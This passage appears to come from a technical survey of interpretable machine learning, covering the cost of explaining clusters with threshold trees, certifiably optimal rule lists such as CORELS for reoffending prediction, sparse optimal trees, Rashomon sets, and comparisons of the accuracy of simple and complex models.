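For k-medians, the random algorithm's guarantee of $1+H_{k-1}$ leaves little room for improvement when $k$ is large. Gupta and colleagues constructed data on which every threshold tree gives a total distance from cases to their centres at least about $\ln k$ times that of the best clustering, and $1+H_{k-1}$ is also close to $\ln k$ for large $k$. In their construction, one centre is at zero, and one case lies one unit from it along each feature. Every other centre has the value 1 on $s$ of the features and 0 on the rest. To separate such a centre from the one at zero, a threshold must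 use one of those $s$ features. It then also cuts off the case that lies along that feature, whose distance from its centre rises from 1 to about $s-1$. When no small selection of features includes one from every centre's set, the tree has to cut off many cases. The harmonic formula is the exact worst case for the random algorithm, but the worst-case ratio for the best tree with ten clusters could be below 3.8.

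Thresholds can increase the k-means error much more, because squaring gives distant mistakes more weight. In the example with three centres, the expected squared distance is 14.3 when the far centres are 10 away and 149 when they are 100 away, and it keeps growing without limit as they move farther. Algorithms for k-means therefore tend to place thresholds in wide gaps and away from the centres. Even so, on some data the error grows by a factor proportional to $k$. The upper and lower bounds on the worst-case factor differ by a factor of $\log\log k$, which is below 2 even for a thousand clusters. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the worst case is proportional to $k$.

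The worst case is much milder with few features. Charikar and Hu (2022) proved that with $d$ features, using thresholds increases the optimal k-means objective by at most a factor of $k^{1-2/d}$ times a power of $\log k$. With two features, the exponent of $k$ is zero, leaving only the logarithmic part. Describing clusters with thresholds is therefore much less risky when the points are clustered in a two-feature plot, although dropping the other features may already have made the clusters worse.

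Extra leaves also help. Makarychev and Shan (2022) showed that if the tree may have slightly more than $k$ leaves, say 10% more, its k-means objective exceeds the optimum by a factor that grows only like a power of $\log k$. Few people would notice the difference between a tree with 20 leaves and one with 22, so a strict limit of one leaf per cluster may not be worth the loss in clustering quality.

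Kulkarni (2026) reports in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* that an AI research agent proved that a deterministic method can achieve $1+H_{k-1}$ when either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed. Other AI agents reviewed the proof, but it has not gone through a formal proof checker. The result would make the k-medians guarantee more dependable without lowering it or closing the gap for k-means.

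### Prices on real data

Measured prices are usually far below these limits. *ExKMC* (Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, 2020) found prices close to 1 on several real datasets, according to *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar, 2024). An earlier version of the 2024 paper reports prices between 1.04 and 1.07 for three clusters of wines, depending on the algorithm, while the worst-case bound for three clusters is 2.5. CART, an ordinary decision-tree program much like ID3, had the highest price, 1.07, so the failure with two outliers did not occur on this dataset. For two clusters of rice grains, all three algorithms had a "price" of about 0.96. A true price cannot be below 1, but the researchers explain that they compared the trees with a clustering slightly worse than the best possible one.

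Fleissner and colleagues also proved that the price approaches 1 as clusters move apart, under certain conditions. For every pair of clusters, they find the feature on which the centres are farthest apart relative to the spread of the cases, and then take the pair with the smallest such separation:

$$q=\min_{a\neq b}\;\max_j\;\frac{|\mu^{(a)}_j-\mu^{(b)}_j|}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu^{(a)}_j$ is the centre of cluster $a$ on feature $j$, and $\sigma_j$ is the average distance of cases from their own centre on that feature. If the clusters are equally large and their cases follow a Laplace distribution, which makes outliers exponentially rare, the k-medians price is at most

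$$1+\frac{q}{e^{\,q/(2(k-1))}-1}.$$

With three clusters and a $q$ of 20, the bound is 1.14. With ten clusters and the same $q$, it is 10.8, which is worse than the general bound of 3.8. It falls to 1.4 only when $q$ reaches 100. More clusters need more separation because all the centres might differ on the same feature. The widest gap between neighbouring centres could then be as narrow as $q/(k-1)$ spreads, and a threshold in the middle would be half that distance from the nearest centres.

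The clusters have to be separated on a single feature. Two long, thin clusters on either side of a slanted line can be clearly distinct in a plot and still overlap on each feature taken alone, which makes $q$ small. The rarity of outliers matters too. Fleissner and colleagues point out that a tree can put almost every case in the right cluster while its error, relative to that of the unrestricted clustering, still grows with $\log k$, because the few mistakes add so much error.

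### Fitting a tree to any clustering

IMM and the random algorithm need a reference clustering with centres, but some methods, such as spectral clustering, produce no centres. Spectral clustering groups cases through a network of links between similar ones, so it can separate two interlocking crescents that k-means would cut across. *SPEX* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) presents a way to fit a threshold tree to any clustering.

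SPEX links every pair of cases that are in the same reference cluster. It then chooses the threshold that breaks the fewest links relative to the number of link ends on each side, and repeats this until the tree has the required number of leaves. In the example with two outliers, separating left from right breaks one link and separating top from bottom breaks none, so SPEX correctly separates top from bottom. CART fails on this example because its splitting criterion rewards separating cases from different clusters but does not directly penalize separating cases from the same one.

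Argov and Wagner measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which checks, for every pair of cases, whether two clusterings both put the pair together, and corrects for chance. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The table gives the results for spectral clustering, using known classes such as tumour type or the digit in an image as the truth. The second column measures fidelity, and the other three measure accuracy.

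| Dataset (features, classes) | Spectral clustering and truth | SPEX tree and spectral clustering | SPEX tree and truth | CART tree and truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (30, 2) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| E. coli proteins (7, 8) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Dry beans (16, 7) | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Handwritten digits (512, 10) | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (512, 10) | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
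| Newsgroup posts (768, 20) | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The SPEX trees lose little accuracy on the first three datasets but more than half of it on the three image and text datasets, where they still do far better than CART. The features of the image and text datasets are numbers that a neural network computed from each image or text, and no single number has an obvious meaning. Single-feature thresholds are therefore a poor choice for such data, because a reader would learn very little from them even if the tree were perfectly accurate.

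A guarantee on cost doesn't ensure fidelity. Esfandiari and colleagues' algorithm builds trees whose cost is within a proven factor of the reference clustering's, while SPEX has no such guarantee for any type of clustering. With k-means as the reference, the algorithm generally did better than SPEX, but its trees still scored only 0.42 for agreement with the reference on the digits and 0.39 on the photographs.

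Fidelity and accuracy also need separate scores on the breast cancer data. With two clusters, the tree is a single threshold on one of the 30 features. One such threshold reproduced the k-means clustering perfectly, but that clustering scored only 0.49 against the true tumour types. The SPEX threshold copied the spectral clustering imperfectly but scored 0.69 against the tumour types, because the spectral clustering was much closer to them.

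Trees with oblique boundaries can avoid the loss. Argov and Wagner cite Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán (2022), who showed that such trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly. But each test in these trees may combine many features, so the reader again has to understand weighted sums.

### What shallower trees gain the reader

A threshold tree that gives each of ten clusters one leaf always has nine thresholds, but the number of tests per case depends on the tree's shape. If each threshold splits off one cluster, some cases need nine tests, and the average is 5.4 when the clusters are equally large. A balanced tree needs at most four tests, and 3.4 on average for equally large clusters. An unbalanced tree can still need few tests on average if the first thresholds split off the largest clusters.

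Someone who only wants to know which cluster a customer belongs to can do the tests one at a time, so the main drawback of a deep tree is the extra time. Depth matters more to a manager who wants to know what kind of customer a cluster contains, because the description includes every condition on the path. Some of those conditions may be redundant. "Spends over $20, over $50 and under $100" is three tests that describe one range, so the number of different features on the path can be a better measure of the description's length than the number of tests.

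IMM's guarantee is also tighter for shallower trees, falling from a factor of 19 at nine tests to 9 at four. But forcing a tree to be shallow can raise its cost. Suppose nine shoppers each buy a different product, a tenth buys nothing, and each shopper is a cluster. The best clustering has zero cost, but a tree can match it only by testing all nine products on the path to the shopper who buys nothing. Any shallower tree puts at least two shoppers together, so its cost is above zero and therefore above any finite multiple of the best clustering's cost.

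## Learning short rule lists from data

The threshold trees in the previous section describe clusters that another method found. A short rule list can make predictions on its own, so the only possible loss is in accuracy. Part of that loss comes from the limit on length, and the rest comes from the search, because a poor search returns a list that is longer or less accurate than necessary.

### Why greedy learning gives long lists

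Standard decision-tree programs such as CART and C4.5 are greedy. They choose the split that best separates the outcomes, divide the cases, and repeat this within each group without revising earlier splits. Greedy rule-list programs add one rule at a time in the same way.

Suppose twelve borrowers default, and three candidate rules flag only defaulters. Rule A flags borrowers 1 to 6, rule B flags 7 to 12, and rule C flags 3 to 10. A greedy program starts with C because it flags the most defaulters. It then needs A to cover borrowers 1 and 2 and B to cover 11 and 12, so it ends with three rules, although A and B would have been enough. Programs that learn decision trees usually shorten a finished tree by cutting splits from the bottom up, which would not remove a poor early choice like C.

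Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, tested this on finished games of tic-tac-toe. Player X can win in eight ways, so eight rules with three conditions each perfectly predict whether X won. A decision tree can express the same rules, but CART was right only 90% of the time and C5.0, a successor to C4.5, 94%. The researchers' own method found the eight rules, helped by their having set it to favor lists of about eight rules with three conditions each.

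The gap is usually smaller on ordinary data. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which the best possible trees beat greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets.

### Bayesian rule lists

Letham and colleagues' method, Bayesian rule lists, treats the list as an unknown and asks which lists are probable given the data. For a list $d$,

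$$p(d\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(\text{data}\mid d)\;p(d).$$

The first factor is high when the list fits the recorded outcomes. The second, the prior, is the list's probability before seeing any data, and it is higher for short lists with few conditions per rule.

They used the method to predict which patients with an irregular heartbeat would have a stroke within a year. The data covered 12,586 patients and more than 4,000 features, mostly diagnoses and drugs. A program first collected every feature and pair of features that at least 10% of patients had, which gave about 2,200 candidate conditions. They set the prior's mean to three rules per list and one condition per rule.

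This prior penalizes each extra rule heavily. Going from five rules to six halves the prior probability of the length. The new rule has two conditions with probability 1/3, and if there are 2,000 such rules to choose from, each has a chance of 1/2,000. Together, these make the longer list 12,000 times less probable before any data are seen. But a large dataset can easily outweigh this penalty. If a rule splits 1,000 patients with a 10% risk into two equal groups with risks of 5% and 15%, the recorded strokes become nearly 80,000 times more probable. That helps explain why the method produced lists about twice as long as the average under the prior.

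There are too many lists to score them all, so the method samples them. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes moving, adding or removing one rule, accepting or rejecting each change so that it visits probable lists more often. Most runs took 50,000 steps. Letham and colleagues then reported the most probable list of roughly average length, because the most probable list overall can be much shorter than most of the samples. One of their lists is below.

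| Line | Condition | Predicted risk of stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| 3 | Transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% |
| 5 | Altered state of consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% |
| 6 | Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
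| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% |

Such lists ranked a random stroke patient above a random patient without a stroke 75.6% of the time, compared with 70.4% for CART and C5.0 and 72.1% for CHADS₂, a score that doctors work out by hand. Learning a list took about 21 minutes. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists raised this to 77.5%, but the averaged model is no longer a short list.

If a sampling program stops at a list with six rules, nobody can tell whether a better list exists or how much better it might be.

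### CORELS and the price of a rule

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented a program that finds the best list and proves that it is the best. They called it CORELS, for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. It also starts from a fixed collection of candidate conditions, each made of one or two features in most of their tests. For a list $d$ with $K$ rules, not counting the final "else", it minimises

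$$R(d)=\frac{\text{number of errors}}{n}+\lambda K.$$

With 1,000 cases and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, each rule adds as much to the score as ten errors. Adding a rule lowers the score only if it removes more than ten errors, and leaves the score unchanged if it removes exactly ten. A list with three rules and 320 errors scores 0.35. A fourth rule that removes eight errors would raise the score to 0.352, so CORELS would leave it out even though it makes the list more accurate.

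The number of possible rule lists grows rapidly with their length. With 122 candidate conditions, there are about 25 billion ways to choose and order five of them, and $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose and order ten. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list one by one would take nine hours for five conditions and 21 million years for ten.

### Discarding lists before finishing them

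CORELS avoids most of this work with branch and bound. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and for each partial list it calculates the lowest score that any completed version could have. If that score is no better than the best found so far, CORELS discards every list that begins with the partial list.

The calculation works because the first rule that applies to a case decides it, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistakes. If $e$ is the number of errors that the rules in a partial list have already made, every list that begins with those $K$ rules scores at least

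$$b=\frac{e}{n}+\lambda K.$$

Suppose the best score so far is 0.35, again with 1,000 cases and a $\lambda$ of 0.01. A partial list with two rules and 335 errors has a bound of 0.355. CORELS can discard every list that starts this way, even if later rules would classify the remaining cases perfectly.

Other bounds discard more lists:

- **Looking one rule ahead.** With two rules and 325 errors, the bound is 0.345, which is still below 0.35. But any longer list costs at least another 0.01, so CORELS need not extend this one.
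- **Minimum support.** Every rule in the best list must classify at least a share $\lambda$ of all cases correctly, here ten. Deleting a rule that gets only seven right would add at most seven errors and save the price of ten.
- **Order.** Lists that contain the same conditions in different orders decide the same cases, so CORELS keeps only the most accurate order. Five conditions have 120 orders.
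- **Identical cases.** If ten people have the same recorded features and six of them reoffend, any model that uses those features gets at least four wrong. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to the bound for cases that the partial list has not yet decided.

The best list can also have no more than $1/(2\lambda)$ rules, or 50 in this example, because an empty list that always predicts the more common outcome is wrong at most half the time. Once CORELS finds a list that scores 0.35, the limit falls to 35.

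Angelino and colleagues removed the bounds one at a time to see how much each helped. They used two datasets, one on reoffending in Florida and the other on whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. With every bound in place, the algorithm took about a minute on each dataset.

| Bound removed | Slowdown, reoffending | Slowdown, weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Looking one rule ahead | 13.3 times | 1.6 times |
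| Minimum support | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Order | 8.4 times | more than 68 times |
| Identical cases | more than 180 times | 3.8 times |

The researchers had to stop the runs marked "more than" before they finished. The most important bound was different for each dataset, so running time on new data is hard to predict. Running time also depends on $\lambda$. On the weapons data, CORELS took 0.6 seconds at a $\lambda$ of 0.04, 70 seconds at 0.01, and about 27 minutes at 0.0025, while the best list grew from two rules to between six and ten. CORELS spends most of its running time proving that no other list is better. On the reoffending data, it typically found the best list within about a second and spent the rest of the minute ruling out the others.

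The proof of optimality shows only that no list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower score on the training data at that value of $\lambda$. A different set of age groups could allow a better list, and the optimal list may not be the most accurate one for new people.

### A three-rule list for reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It relies on more than 130 questions and does not reveal how it reaches a score. The news organisation ProPublica published records of people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores. Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of these records to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. With a $\lambda$ of 0.005, CORELS typically found this list:

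1. If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if they are aged 21–22 and have two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

(One version of the list in the paper gives the second age range as 21–23, but 21–22 matches the age groups in the data.) On people left out of the training data, such lists were right 66.5% of the time, about as often as COMPAS.

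The first rule applies to a 19-year-old man regardless of his record, so the list predicts that he will be charged again even if he has no prior offences. A 24-year-old man with three prior offences is too old for the first two rules and has one offence too few for the third, so the list predicts that he will not be charged again.

The 24-year-old's result is fragile. Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on ten overlapping portions of the data. In about seven, it found the three rules above, and in about three, it added a rule that predicts yes for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. At this $\lambda$, a rule has to remove about 31 errors from the 6,217 training cases to be included, and the extra rule presumably removes close to that many. The researchers also ran CORELS with only age and prior offences as features. That list predicts yes for anyone with more than three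 prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three, and it was again about as accurate as COMPAS.

| List | 19-year-old man, no prior offences | 24-year-old man, three prior offences |
|---|---|---|
| Three rules | yes | no |
| Four rules | yes | yes |
| Age and prior offences only | no | yes |

The three lists are short and about equally accurate, and each is provably the best for its own data and candidates, but no two agree on both men. A defendant shown one of these lists will understand the prediction, but may not realise that an equally good list would have reversed it.

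A list this short makes possible causes of unfairness easier to see. ProPublica had criticised COMPAS because its false alarms were more common for Black defendants, and the CORELS lists have the same problem. They don't use race, even when it was a candidate feature. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from age and criminal history, since Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and have more prior offences.

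### Sparse optimal trees

A rule list is a decision tree in which every test leads either to a prediction or to the next test. Ordinary trees can branch on both sides, so there are many more trees than lists of the same depth, and finding the best one is harder. Solvers for sparse optimal trees minimise almost the same objective as CORELS, with leaves in place of rules:

$$\text{error rate}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves}.$$

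Babbar and colleagues explain how GOSDT, a leading solver of this kind, works. Once a tree has split borrowers by income, the best subtree for high earners does not depend on the best subtree for low earners. GOSDT therefore solves the two parts separately. It stores the answers for reuse, because different sequences of splits often lead to the same group of borrowers. It also keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best score for each part, where lower scores are better. If the best tree that splits first on income scores at least 0.31, and the best tree that splits first on debt scores at most 0.30, GOSDT drops income as a first split.

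Even so, such solvers are practical only for shallow trees and tens of features. In the worst case, they must consider about $(2k)^d$ groups of cases for $k$ yes/no features and depth $d$. With 100 features, that is 320 billion groups at depth five and 64 trillion at depth six.

SPLIT, Babbar and colleagues' own method, saves time by searching thoroughly only near the top of the tree. They found that greedy choices reduce accuracy a lot near the top but very little near the leaves, where only a few splits remain. For a tree of depth five, SPLIT tries every combination of splits in the first two levels and fills in the rest greedily. After choosing the best top, it replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, tries every possible first split, completes each tree greedily, keeps the best first split, and then repeats the process in each branch.

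On bicycle rental data, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one, with similar scores. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples LicketySPLIT's running time, but can multiply that of an exact search by 32 at depth five. For very small trees, the new methods can be slightly slower than GOSDT, but all of them finish in about a second.

SPLIT gains this speed by giving up the proof that its tree is the best, though it never does worse on the training data than a greedy method under the same constraints. In the stairway light example from an earlier section, with two switches, LicketySPLIT tries a split on one, finds that the other then predicts the light perfectly, and keeps the split. A greedy program would not favor that split, because it doesn't improve predictions by itself. With three switches, a single split leaves a two-switch problem that greedy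 completion cannot solve, so one level of lookahead is not enough.

Most solvers also need yes/no features, such as "age over 50". A column with 1,000 different values can produce 999 of them. Analysts usually reduce the number beforehand, so any proof of optimality applies only to the thresholds they kept. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) presents an exact method for numerical features.

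### Many good lists and trees

The conflicting lists for reoffending are a reason to look at more than one model. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose score is within a small margin of the best. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every rule list in this set, and Babbar and colleagues' RESPLIT approximates the set for decision trees. For the home-equity credit data described at the start, RESPLIT returned 542 trees, of which 528 were within the margin. On two other datasets, 40% or more of its trees fell outside the margin, though most of those were only slightly outside it.

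Computing these sets exactly is slow. Babbar and colleagues tested RESPLIT by measuring how much each feature matters across all good trees, which required ten sets per dataset. On the bicycle data, the exact method took about four hours and RESPLIT just over three minutes, with almost identical conclusions. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an "anytime" method, which a user can stop early and still have some of the near-optimal trees. It defines the margin as a percentage of the best score. If the best score is 0.30, a 5% margin admits trees scoring up to 0.315, while the absolute margin of 0.01 used with RESPLIT would admit trees scoring up to 0.31.

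An analyst with hundreds of equally good trees can choose one that readers find plausible, or check whether they all give a particular applicant the same prediction. But nobody can read the whole set, so it does not replace a single short model.

### The hidden length of an ordered list

A rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so a late rule is longer than it looks. If every rule has two conditions, each of the first four can fail in two ways, which gives 16 ways to reach the fifth. A complete description of whom the fifth rule covers has to include all 16.

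To explain a single decision, a reader needs only the conditions of the rule that applied and one failed condition from each earlier rule that would have given a different answer. In one CORELS list for the New York stops, the first two rules predict a weapon for people stopped because of a suspicious object and for stops on the transit system. The third predicts no weapon in public housing, and the fourth predicts a weapon in Manhattan. An explanation of a prediction under the fourth rule needs to say only that the stop was in Manhattan and not in public housing. It can leave out the first two rules because they would also have predicted a weapon. But someone who reads only the fourth rule will be wrong about many stops in Manhattan's public housing.

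The stroke list is harder, because every line gives a different risk. Line 6 gives people of 70 or under a 4.6% risk, but only if no earlier line applies to them, so a 65-year-old who has had a mini-stroke gets at least 23.8%. The last line has no conditions of its own, yet its 8.7% depends on six features, because it applies only to people over 70 with none of the five diagnoses above it. A 55-year-old with hemiplegia but none of the other diagnoses gets 4.6%, the lowest risk on the list, because line 1 requires an age over 60.

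A doctor who applies the list from the top avoids these difficulties, but a patient who sees only the line that decided their case still faces them. Babbar and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues (2018) in which people rated deep trees as more interpretable than shallow ones with the same number of leaves. A rule list is the deepest tree for its number of leaves, so this is some evidence in favour of lists, though the study relied on people's ratings and did not test their understanding.

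### Rule sets and interpretable DNFs

Rule sets avoid these hidden conditions, but their rules can conflict. Ranking the rules settles any conflict but restores an order, so a reader must again check whether a higher-ranked rule applies.

One way to prevent conflicts is to write rules for only one outcome and predict the other when no rule applies. Logicians call such a model a DNF (disjunctive normal form). It predicts yes if all the conditions of at least one rule hold. The three-rule list for reoffending is equivalent to a DNF because all its rules predict yes and their order makes no difference.

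A DNF can still give one outcome much longer explanations than the other. Suppose a lender approves anyone who satisfies at least one of ten rules, each with two conditions on different features. Two facts are enough to explain an approval, but explaining a refusal takes ten, one failed condition from each rule. Refused applicants are also the most likely to ask for a reason.

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, call a model interpretable only if every decision, yes or no, has an explanation of at most $k$ conditions. An explanation is a set of conditions, all true of the case, that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A decision tree with at most $k$ tests on any path meets this standard, since the path is the explanation. Cooper and colleagues point out that rule lists may fail it, because the number of conditions needed to explain a decision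 can grow with the number of features.

A short explanation of an outcome guarantees a short list of changes that would produce it. If three facts fully explain one applicant's approval, giving a refused applicant those three values must produce an approval too. The reverse is not true. Suppose a light is on only when an odd number of its twenty switches are up. Flipping any one switch changes the light, but explaining why it is on requires the positions of all twenty.

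The requirement also limits the size of the whole model. Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision has an explanation of at most $k$ conditions, then $k^k$ rules are enough to describe all the yes decisions, and another $k^k$ are enough for the no decisions. When $k$ is 3, each set needs at most 27 rules, even with thousands of features.

Their new kind of model, the nested $k$-DNF, meets the standard without being a small tree. It arranges conditions in a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. Each rule takes some number of conditions from the left end of each row, with at most $k$ in total. For a $k$ of 2, a lender's grid might be:

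| | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | steady income | low debt |
| Row 2 | long credit history | no missed payments |

The lender approves applicants who have a steady income and low debt, a steady income and a long credit history, or a long credit history and no missed payments. The first condition that an applicant fails in each row explains a refusal. Someone with a steady income, high debt and a short credit history fails "low debt" in row 1 and "long credit history" in row 2, and those two failures rule out all three rules. This always works because a rule that includes a failed condition also includes the first failed condition in that condition's row. There are $k$ rows, so at most $k$ failures are needed to explain any refusal.

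A tree with at most two tests per path could not express this policy, because it can test only three features and the policy depends on four. In experiments, Cooper and colleagues found nested DNFs competitive with decision trees in accuracy. Some simple rules still fit neither form. If a lender approves anyone who passes at least three of five checks, the results of three checks are enough to explain any decision, but a tree needs paths of five tests and no nested 3-DNF can express the rule.

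## How much accuracy simple models lose on real data

Two well-known papers disagree about how often a simple model can match a complex one, as the three-rule list for predicting reoffending matched COMPAS. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict in prediction. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction, and random forests, his own method, A+ for prediction but F for interpretability. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

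The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this view in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calling the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argued that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of loan applications, once an analyst has prepared the data. People who understand a model can also find and fix mistakes in the data, so interpretability may even raise accuracy.

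The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Breiman compared the models that standard programs produced, while Rudin allows for preparing the features carefully and searching hard for a good simple model. A forest can beat the tree that CART finds even if a better small tree exists. Rudin also excludes data such as photographs, where a single pixel means very little.

### Why a good simple model might exist

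Breiman's paper also contains the idea behind the main argument for Rudin's view. He noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set is the set of models in a class that come within a chosen margin of the best one. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. They measure its size with the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

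Suppose first that the simple models lie scattered at random among the complex ones. If a share $r$ of all models is good and there are $N$ simple models, the chance that at least one simple model is good is about

$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

The chance that at least one of 500 simple models is good is 99% if one model in a hundred is good, but only 5% if one in ten thousand is.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample, so they also give a version with more realistic assumptions. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance $\delta$ of it, and that the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. The simple model nearest to the best complex one then has a loss at most $K\delta$ higher. If that is within the margin, the simple model belongs to the Rashomon set. A large set has room for many good models that are far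 apart, each with its own simple model nearby, so it contains many good simple models. This conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption, which already places simple models close to the good ones and which analysts can rarely check.

Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 classification datasets with five methods, ranging from logistic regression and single trees to random forests and boosted trees. Boosted trees add up many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. When the Rashomon ratio was large, the five methods' accuracies were within about five percentage points of one another, and each method did about as well on new cases as on the training data.

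A "large" ratio in this experiment was about $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ percent. The ratios are this small because the researchers estimated them among full trees of depth seven, which have 128 leaves and therefore about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible combinations of yes and no labels. If roughly one combination works for each good arrangement of splits, a ratio of $10^{-38}$ percent means that about 3% of split arrangements are good.

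Analysts can use this result without calculating the ratio. If several standard methods perform about equally well, a long search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. But similar performance only suggests a large ratio, because it also occurred on some datasets with small ratios. The five-point margin is also wide. A model that misclassifies 25% of applicants counts as nearly as good as one that misclassifies 20%, a difference many lenders would consider important.

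### When there is no good simple model

The argument can fail even when there are many good models, if none of them is simple in the required way. In the earlier example of a square with a diagonal boundary, tilting the line slightly changes few predictions, so many weighted sums are almost perfect. But a threshold tree needs at least 50 leaves to reduce its error to 1%. If "simple" means a tree with ten leaves, the Rashomon set can be large without containing any simple model.

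The argument is less informative when the Rashomon ratio is small. In some of those cases, the five methods performed very differently. Semenova and colleagues also warn that their way of estimating the ratio may not suit images. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can require a long search, as the running times of CORELS showed.

### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, ask why Rashomon sets are often large for data about people. Their answer is noise in the outcomes. Whether someone reoffends may depend on whether they find a job next year, which no feature records. Their argument has four steps:

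1. **Noise makes errors more variable.** Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and a fifth of all outcomes then flip at random. Its error rate rises to 26%, and the variance of its errors (the error rate times one minus the error rate) rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. **Training results become less reliable.** With $n$ cases and variance $\sigma^2$, the main term in their bound on the gap between training error and error on new cases grows with $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$.
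3. **Analysts choose simpler models.** They notice the gap when they test models on cases left out of training. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, this kind of testing selected shallower CART trees.
4. **A larger share of simple models is good.** On 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the researchers allowed deeper trees. Extra depth creates new bad trees faster than new good ones, so an analyst who has moved to shallow trees has a better chance of finding an even simpler one that works.

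The advantage can disappear with more data. The second step depends on the ratio of variance to the number of cases, so about twice as many cases would offset the noise in the example. A lender with millions of records might therefore gain from a complex model even if repayment is hard to predict.

Noise has a less welcome effect on fidelity. If the lowest error rate in a class is $e$ and the margin is $\theta$, the average disagreement between good models, counting models with identical predictions once, is at most

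$$2(e+\theta)(1-e-\theta)+2\theta.$$

With a margin of one percentage point, the limit is 13% of cases when the best model is wrong on 5%, and 45% when it is wrong on 30%. So on noisy data, a simple model can match a complex one's accuracy and still make very different predictions.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so Semenova and colleagues also added noise to 12 datasets. The number of good trees tended to rise, and on most datasets the trees also disagreed more. On the home-equity credit data, disagreement stayed about the same, probably because those data were already noisy. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, but they conclude that it is wrong to expect black-box models to be more accurate in areas such as criminal justice and lending. Their evidence suggests that a good simple model is more likely to exist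 in those areas, but it does not show how much accuracy any particular one would lose.

### Comparisons across many datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with decision trees limited to six levels. On the 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes, most methods performed about equally well, though explainable boosting machines, a standard version of the additive models with curves and heat maps, had a slight lead. The optimal trees from GOSDT were slightly less accurate than ordinary greedy trees but much smaller, and they took roughly a hundred times longer to train.

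The choice of method mattered much more on the 137 datasets where the outcome was a number. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, did best. Small trees did clearly worse, and plain linear formulas did worst. The result for trees is unsurprising, because a tree with six levels has at most 64 leaves and so can predict at most 64 different numbers.

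Symbolic regression became less competitive as the number of cases grew. Its equations stayed short, and extra computing time did not help, so Billa and colleagues suspect that its strict bias toward short equations kept it from capturing finer patterns. This fits the argument about noise, because with more data a model can include more detail before it starts fitting noise.

The study included no random forests or boosted trees, so it does not measure the gap that Breiman and Rudin disagree about. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) measured that gap on 12 datasets in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*. They split every numerical feature at its median to make it a yes/no feature, selected up to ten features and computed the most accurate formula that used them. If a formula with fewer features came within a percentage point of the best,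 they chose it instead. They compared the results with tuned random forests and tuned XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Short formula | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 80.7% | 79.0% | 78.2% |
| Breast cancer | 95.9% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Colon | 80.6% | 72.6% | 83.9% |

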